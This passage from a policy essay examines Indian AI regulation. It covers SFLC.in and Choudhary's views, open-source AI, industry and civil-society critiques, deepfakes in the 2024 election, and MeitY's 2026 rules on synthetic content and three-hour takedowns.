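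Choudhary has made no known statement on the Mission. Her list would be easy to apply to it, because the government can write conditions into a funding agreement without going to Parliament. It could ask a company that wants a million subsidised GPU hours for its lending business to publish its rejection rates by district. It could ask much less of a student who wants fifty hours. The added cost would be small compared with the subsidy. These conditions would not apply to a company that buys its own chips, so they could not replace a general law.

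### The November 2024 speech

Choudhary came closest to stating a general principle in her opening speech at SFLC.in's New Delhi event. She said AI systems had progressed from matching patterns to imitating human behaviour, which raised urgent questions about ethics and rights. The Quint reports that she wanted India to adopt "proactive and pro-innovation regulations" instead of merely reacting to problems, but "not at the cost of human rights", equity or the environment.

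She was objecting to certain harms of innovation, not to innovation itself, though some people in industry would read the second half of that sentence as a limit on the first. Under a rule against discrimination, a bank can still use AI to judge loan applications faster and more cheaply, but it cannot profit by excluding people because of their caste. "Proactive" rules can also help companies, because a company can plan for a duty it knows about two years ahead. The March 2024 advisory gave start-ups no chance to plan.

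It is harder to decide what to do when the two aims conflict. A bank's most accurate model may also be the one that rejects most people in poor districts. Choudhary's sentence suggests that rights should take priority, but she does not say there how much accuracy the bank must give up. Her speech also covers the environment, which the BusinessLine list leaves out. That omission is notable because the government is subsidising thousands of chips that use a lot of power. A reporting duty could cover data centres' use of electricity and water, though she has not said whether she had this in mind.

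### SFLC.in and open-source AI

On AI policy, Choudhary and SFLC.in sound most alike when it comes to open source. In an unsigned position statement, SFLC.in argues for open systems that anyone can use and learn from, whatever their income or social status. It calls the companies leading the AI race "data miners" and objects to Indian states' use of facial recognition.

SFLC.in promised a research paper, *Harnessing Open Source in AI*, at the November 2024 event. In 2025 two of its staff, Vignesh and Angela Thomas, described the work in *Harnessing Open-Source in AI*, a talk proposal to FOSS United, which promotes free software in India. The people they interviewed disagreed about what "open" means. Some thought it was enough to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, while others wanted full disclosure of the training data. The proposal listed misuse, data manipulation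 and environmental strain among the risks. FOSS United rejected the talk, but it hosted a consultation with SFLC.in in Hyderabad in January 2026. SFLC.in's *Understanding Trust and Safety in AI* says that one of the closed-door roundtables there dealt with open-source AI.

In February 2026, SFLC.in announced Choudhary's appearance on a panel at the AI Impact Summit in an unsigned post, *Building Resilience and breaking dependency in enterprise and public sector*. The post calls open source "a structural strategy for accountability and independence" in public sector AI. According to OpenUK, Choudhary argued on the panel that sovereignty requires cultural representation as well as collaboration.

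There is a strong case that open models increase independence, because a state government that builds its crop advice service on one can switch suppliers when prices rise, or adapt the service to a local language without asking permission. The case that they improve accountability is weaker. The tailor's bank could use a fully open model and still keep its data, cut-off score and rejection rates secret. Openness would help an outside expert examine the model, but she would need the bank's records to find out how the model had affected her district.

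Open models also affect who should carry the duties. Mittal cites a survey by the Competition Commission of India in which 76% of start-ups said they built their applications on open-source technology. A law that binds only developers would miss many of these companies, which adapt other developers' models. Developers also cannot stop people who download an open model from removing its safety features. Both points support Choudhary's remark to The Hindu that AI principles should be embedded in the organisations that deploy the systems.

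### Objections from industry and from the left

Companies mostly complain about uncertainty. At the November 2024 event, Saikat Saha, technology director at the industry association Nasscom, cited continuing "regulatory uncertainties" and asked for open consultation among large companies, small ones and others. The complaint is fair, given how the government behaved that year, but it justifies clear rules and proper notice, not exempting companies from duties. IMA India, a business research firm, observes that the gaps in Indian law vary by sector, company size and use, so leaving the law unchanged would not give companies certainty either.

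Other executives are happy with the present approach. In IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026), Sandip Patel, the head of IBM in India and South Asia, called it "very smart" and described AI governance as critical. IBM sells AI to businesses, so Patel has an interest in light rules. Small companies have a better reason to worry about strict ones, because a start-up with six employees may have to delay its product for an audit, while a large supplier can spread the cost over thousands of customers. That is a good reason to scale duties to a company's size and the harm it could do.

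Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, researchers at the non-profit IT for Change, criticise light-touch policy in *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI*, an interview with Kalia. They argue that Indian policy mainly helps companies to compete. The state pays for computing, opens public datasets to businesses and offers tax incentives, while citizens' rights and companies' responsibilities remain weak. They want a general law that extends fundamental rights to AI, including affirmative action for vulnerable groups, with further laws for particular sectors and new bodies to enforce them.

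They also think the debate focuses too much on biased products. Even if the tailor's bank corrected its model, nothing would change for the workers who labelled its training data or the people who lost land to a data centre. A few companies could still control the models every bank relied on. Choudhary's list barely touches these problems, because most of it protects people as consumers, performers or voters. Her support for open source addresses concentrated power more directly, but an open licence does not give a small company the chips or data it needs to compete.

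This criticism applies more to the IndiaAI Mission than to Choudhary, who also wants more than voluntary promises. Gurumurthy and Chami are less clear about how their programme would work, and they admit that nobody knows how to get the international agreement on training data that they want. But one of their practical proposals would improve her list. They want AI systems to be checked continuously after release, because harms often appear only once people use them. The bank might find nothing wrong in a test before launch and see the pattern in the four districts only after several thousand applications.

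Their call for affirmative action is also less radical in lending than it sounds, because the Reserve Bank already requires most commercial banks to direct 40% of their credit to priority sectors, including farming, small businesses and poorer borrowers. A bank can meet that target nationally while its model rejects most applicants in the tailor's district, so the regulator would also need to check local figures.

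## Deepfakes and elections

Choudhary has spoken about election integrity more often than about any other item on her BusinessLine list. In an interview with the Economic Times, which SFLC.in summarises without a date or direct quotations, she said deepfakes could undermine the integrity and credibility of democratic processes, especially during elections. She argued that anyone can find and use the tools to make deepfakes, but the tools to counter them are still inaccessible. She wanted newsrooms, government and platforms to work together on the problem.

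That could mean little more than voluntary cooperation, but her other remarks about the 2024 election suggest she wanted legal pressure too. SFLC.in's *How Google and Meta’s Ad transparency reports reveal—and conceal—political Ad spend* cites a separate Economic Times article on political advertising, in which she predicted that companies would keep playing "fast and loose" with transparency reports wherever the law was not strict. In IFEX's *Ballots, bots and beyond*, she urged people to keep pushing their elected representatives and to "call out the hypocrisy of tech platforms". SFLC.in reports that she also told India Today that the government's two advisories lacked the concrete detail needed to carry them out. The complaint was fair, because the March 2024 advisory contained no guidance on how to recognise the threats to elections that companies were told to prevent.

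### AI in the 2024 campaign

About 642 million people voted between 19 April and 1 June 2024. A few days before voting began, two deepfake videos appeared in which the Bollywood stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to accuse Modi of breaking his campaign promises. They drew millions of views. Digital Narratives' *Artificial intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th general elections* attributes the videos to the opposition Congress party. But the actors' police complaints were about the accounts that released and shared the videos, so they do not establish who made them. Viewers could easily mistake a false endorsement like these for a real one, which was the kind of harm Choudhary had in mind.

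Other AI videos were jokes that probably fooled very few people. Modi's party, the BJP, shared one showing a jailed opponent playing the guitar and singing a Bollywood song. Congress changed the words of a song to mock Modi for supposedly giving the country to big business. Both examples come from GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology.

Parties also used AI to promote their own candidates, translating speeches and cloning local politicians' voices for personalised phone calls. GNET reports more than 50 million such calls in the two months before the election, at about an eighth of the cost of a human call centre. The politicians had presumably agreed to this, but a voter might still have thought her local representative had rung her personally. A spoken notice at the start of the call would have prevented the confusion. Index on Censorship describes a video in which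 a dead politician appeared to back his son. This case is harder because, although the family can authorise such a video, nobody can know whether the father would have agreed to it.

AI also gives politicians a new way to deny real recordings. In 2023 the BJP politician K. Annamalai released two audio clips in which P. Thiagarajan, a minister in Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse his party colleagues of corruption. Thiagarajan said AI had fabricated them. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, experts consulted by the news site Rest of World found that someone might have tampered with the first clip but that the second was authentic.

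The case supports Choudhary's point about tools, since an ordinary voter could not have done that analysis. But wider access to detection software would solve only part of the problem. Sam Gregory, who runs programmes at the human rights group WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that detectors tend to work only on particular kinds of manipulation and that any tip for spotting fakes soon becomes outdated. Newsrooms therefore need trained people as well as software, and Gregory thought many journalists lacked basic verification skills.

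### Measuring the effect on voters

India had one public service of the kind Choudhary wanted. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, set up under a fact-checking coalition called the Misinformation Combat Alliance, lets people send suspicious material through WhatsApp (World Economic Forum, 2024). It gave voters without detection software a way to have a clip checked.

The number of items people send to such a service does not measure how many voters saw a fake, believed it or changed their minds because of it. Senders choose what to submit, and an item may be a genuine recording or an advertisement for a fake investment scheme. To estimate a video's effect on voters, researchers would have to compare people who had seen it with similar people who had not. That is difficult when so much sharing takes place in private WhatsApp chats.

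SFLC.in kept a record of how political parties used AI, on a web page it created in 2020 and revived in July 2023. According to IFEX, each entry summarised a news report and described the AI content and how it had reached the public. The way it reached the public matters because a joke on a party's official account is less likely to mislead people than the same clip forwarded without its source. But the record relied on press coverage, so it would have missed a cloned-voice call to a village if no reporter heard about it.

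On 28 March 2024 SFLC.in also wrote to the Election Commission, which runs India's elections, and to X, Meta, Google, Snap and OpenAI. It asked the companies for proportionate measures, such as fact-checking labels and access to official information about voting. In early May, after two of the seven rounds of voting, the Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them.

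IFEX cites an April 2024 survey in which 75% of Indian internet users said they had encountered deepfakes. That figure includes non-political deepfakes and misses any that respondents did not recognize as fake. The German think tank DGAP concluded that AI had not necessarily caused the serious repercussions some people feared, though there was very little transparency about its use. This evidence supports Choudhary's warning about credibility but does not show that deepfakes decided the election, a claim she is not known to have made.

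### The rules on synthetic content

MeitY published draft rules on "synthetically generated information" on 22 October 2025 and final rules on 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later. The final rules amend the 2021 due diligence rules, so a platform that breaks them can lose safe harbour. Mondaq's *India's Draft IT Rules 2025* describes the original labelling plan, and Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026* sets out what replaced it.

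| | October 2025 draft | Rules in force since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Any computer-made or altered information that seems authentic, including text | Realistic audio, images and video, with exemptions for text and good-faith editing |
| Label on images and video | At least 10% of the display area | Prominent and easy to notice, with no fixed size |
| Label on audio | During the first 10% of the running time | A prominent notice at the start |
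| Deadline for obeying a removal order | No change from 36 hours | Three hours |

If a user makes a realistic video of a politician with an online AI tool that counts as an intermediary, the tool must label the video and, where technically feasible, embed metadata that helps trace it to the tool. When the user uploads the video to a large social media platform, the platform must ask whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and display a label. Neither the tool nor the platform may let people remove the label or metadata.

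A video can be unlawful even if it is labelled. Services must also use reasonable technical measures to stop certain kinds of synthetic content, including non-consensual sexual images, forged documents and deceptive portrayals of real people or events. Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or an authorised official. The deadline for user complaints about nudity or impersonation has dropped from 24 hours to two, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

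The three-hour deadline applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it is AI-generated. It is the most far-reaching change in the rules, but it was not in the October draft, so the public had no chance to comment on it.

It also remains unclear which AI companies the rules cover. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that a chatbot's status as an intermediary depends on the service it provides and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This leaves developers to work out for themselves whether they are intermediaries, or wait for a court to decide.

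### Further amendments proposed in 2026

On 30 March 2026 MeitY proposed a second set of amendments. One would require intermediaries to obey the ministry's written clarifications, advisories, codes of practice and guidelines to keep safe harbour. In *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), Human Rights Watch called on the government to withdraw the whole package. The group also objected to a proposal that would apply the code of ethics for news publishers to ordinary users who comment on current affairs.

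In March 2024, lawyers could argue that a ministry advisory created no binding duty. The new clause on advisories would largely settle that argument in the ministry's favour, because a platform that ignored an advisory would risk losing its safe harbour. The platform could still ask a court to find that the ministry had exceeded its powers under the IT Act.

In April MeitY added a proposal on labels and extended the consultation to 7 May. A video would have to show its AI label throughout, so a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough, ThePrint reports. This would help people who see only a clip from the middle, but it would also spoil some films and comedy sketches for viewers who already know the material is AI-made.

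As far as is known, none of these proposals had taken effect by early December. In August an official said the ministry might bring in the clause on advisories separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

The ministry has issued another advisory, which asks platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, including the alleged violation. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported this on 2 December. The advisory would make removals easier to challenge, but it does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. Platforms may also be free to ignore it, because the clause on advisories is not yet in force.

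### SFLC.in's warning about censorship

Choudhary has made no known comment on the 2026 rules. In an unsigned statement, *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*, SFLC.in accepted that the government needs to deal with harmful synthetic content. It welcomed the rules' exemptions for text and good-faith use, their separation of lawful from unlawful synthetic content, and their recognition that some technical measures may not be feasible.

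SFLC.in mainly warns that the short deadlines rule out human review and will lead platforms to monitor and censor too much. It also objects that a platform can lose safe harbour merely for knowing about a violation and failing to act. This penalty is severe given how unreliable detectors are, and it gives platforms another reason to delete videos they are unsure about.

SFLC.in also objects that the rules require permanent labels without setting a technical standard for them, which it considers infeasible. Its other objection is that the rules let platforms give a complainant information about the user who broke them, without prescribing a procedure. A politician could try to use that provision to find out who runs an anonymous parody account, though it would apply only if the account had broken the law.

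### Pulkit Mani's impression of Modi

In March 2026 the comedian Pulkit Mani posted a short video on Instagram that imitated Modi's exuberant way of greeting foreign leaders. It received about 16 million views before Instagram withheld it in India, citing a "legal demand", according to SFLC.in's *Shrinking Digital Space for Humor, Satire, Parody, Sarcasm, and Irony in India*.

Mani performed the impression in person, so the video was not a deepfake and needed no AI label. The three-hour deadline could still apply. The Wire blames the new deadline for the removal of what appears to be the same video, but the notice SFLC.in quotes does not identify the law behind the demand. The government could instead have used section 69A, which has its own procedure.

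If the order did come under the three-hour rule, someone at Instagram would have had three hours to decide whether an impression of the prime minister was unlawful. Indian courts have repeatedly protected satire, so a lawyer with a day to review the order might well have advised the company to question it. Instagram might have complied anyway, because Meta has a large business in India to protect, but a three-hour deadline makes it harder to resist even for a platform that wants to.

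Creators can challenge a block in court, but only after it has hidden their satire from the public. The owner of @DrNimoYadav, a parody account on X, challenged its blocking in the Delhi High Court. The court allowed the account to return but kept some posts blocked.

Mani's was one of many removals that month. The journalist Murali Krishnan (2026) reported in *India sees spike in social media censorship amid Iran war* that the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had documented at least 42 account restrictions by 19 March. Platforms removed cartoons, parody and some AI-generated posts by opposition politicians. An unnamed official told Krishnan that the government had "no intent to target legitimate criticism" and wanted to stop misleading content from inflaming a tense situation. Krishnan found no proof of an order aimed at critics of India's policy on Iran, but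 the government keeps its orders secret, so outsiders cannot check the official's account either.

### The case for the rules

The final rules handle labelling better than the draft did. Anand, Bhatnagar and Puranik (2025), in *Rethinking India’s Draft Rules For Synthetically Generated Content*, criticised the draft's definition as overbroad and ambiguous. That definition could have covered a holiday photo with brighter colours, and requiring a label over a tenth of the picture would have been absurd. The final rules exempt routine editing and drop the fixed label size, which answers much of that criticism.

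The rules also address serious harms. A fake video of a minister recommending an investment can cost viewers their savings in an afternoon. A fake nude image can spread through a school before the victim learns how to complain, so even two hours is a long time. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, defended the rules in Parliament in August 2026 as a response to the threat from deepfakes.

But these examples justify fast removal only for particular kinds of content. Most political cartoons do no more damage in 36 hours than in three, and the public loses more when officials can suppress one quickly. Supreme Court Observer's *Tick Tock Takedown* says the three-hour window arguably reverses the Shreya Singhal ruling by encouraging platforms to remove content first and review it later. The ruling formally still stands, since the deadline still starts with a court order or government notice,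 but platforms no longer have time to question an order.

MeitY could keep the short deadlines for intimate images, financial fraud and false information about how to vote, and give platforms more time to review political speech. For most political posts, it could also require platforms to tell the author why the post was removed and who ordered the removal. This would have given Mani a chance to object without delaying the removal of fake nude images.

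The rules also do little for newsrooms, the first group Choudhary named in her interview. Fraudsters will not declare that their videos are AI-generated, so journalists will still have to identify the most harmful fakes themselves. The rules don't give local newspapers the software or training to do that just before a vote.
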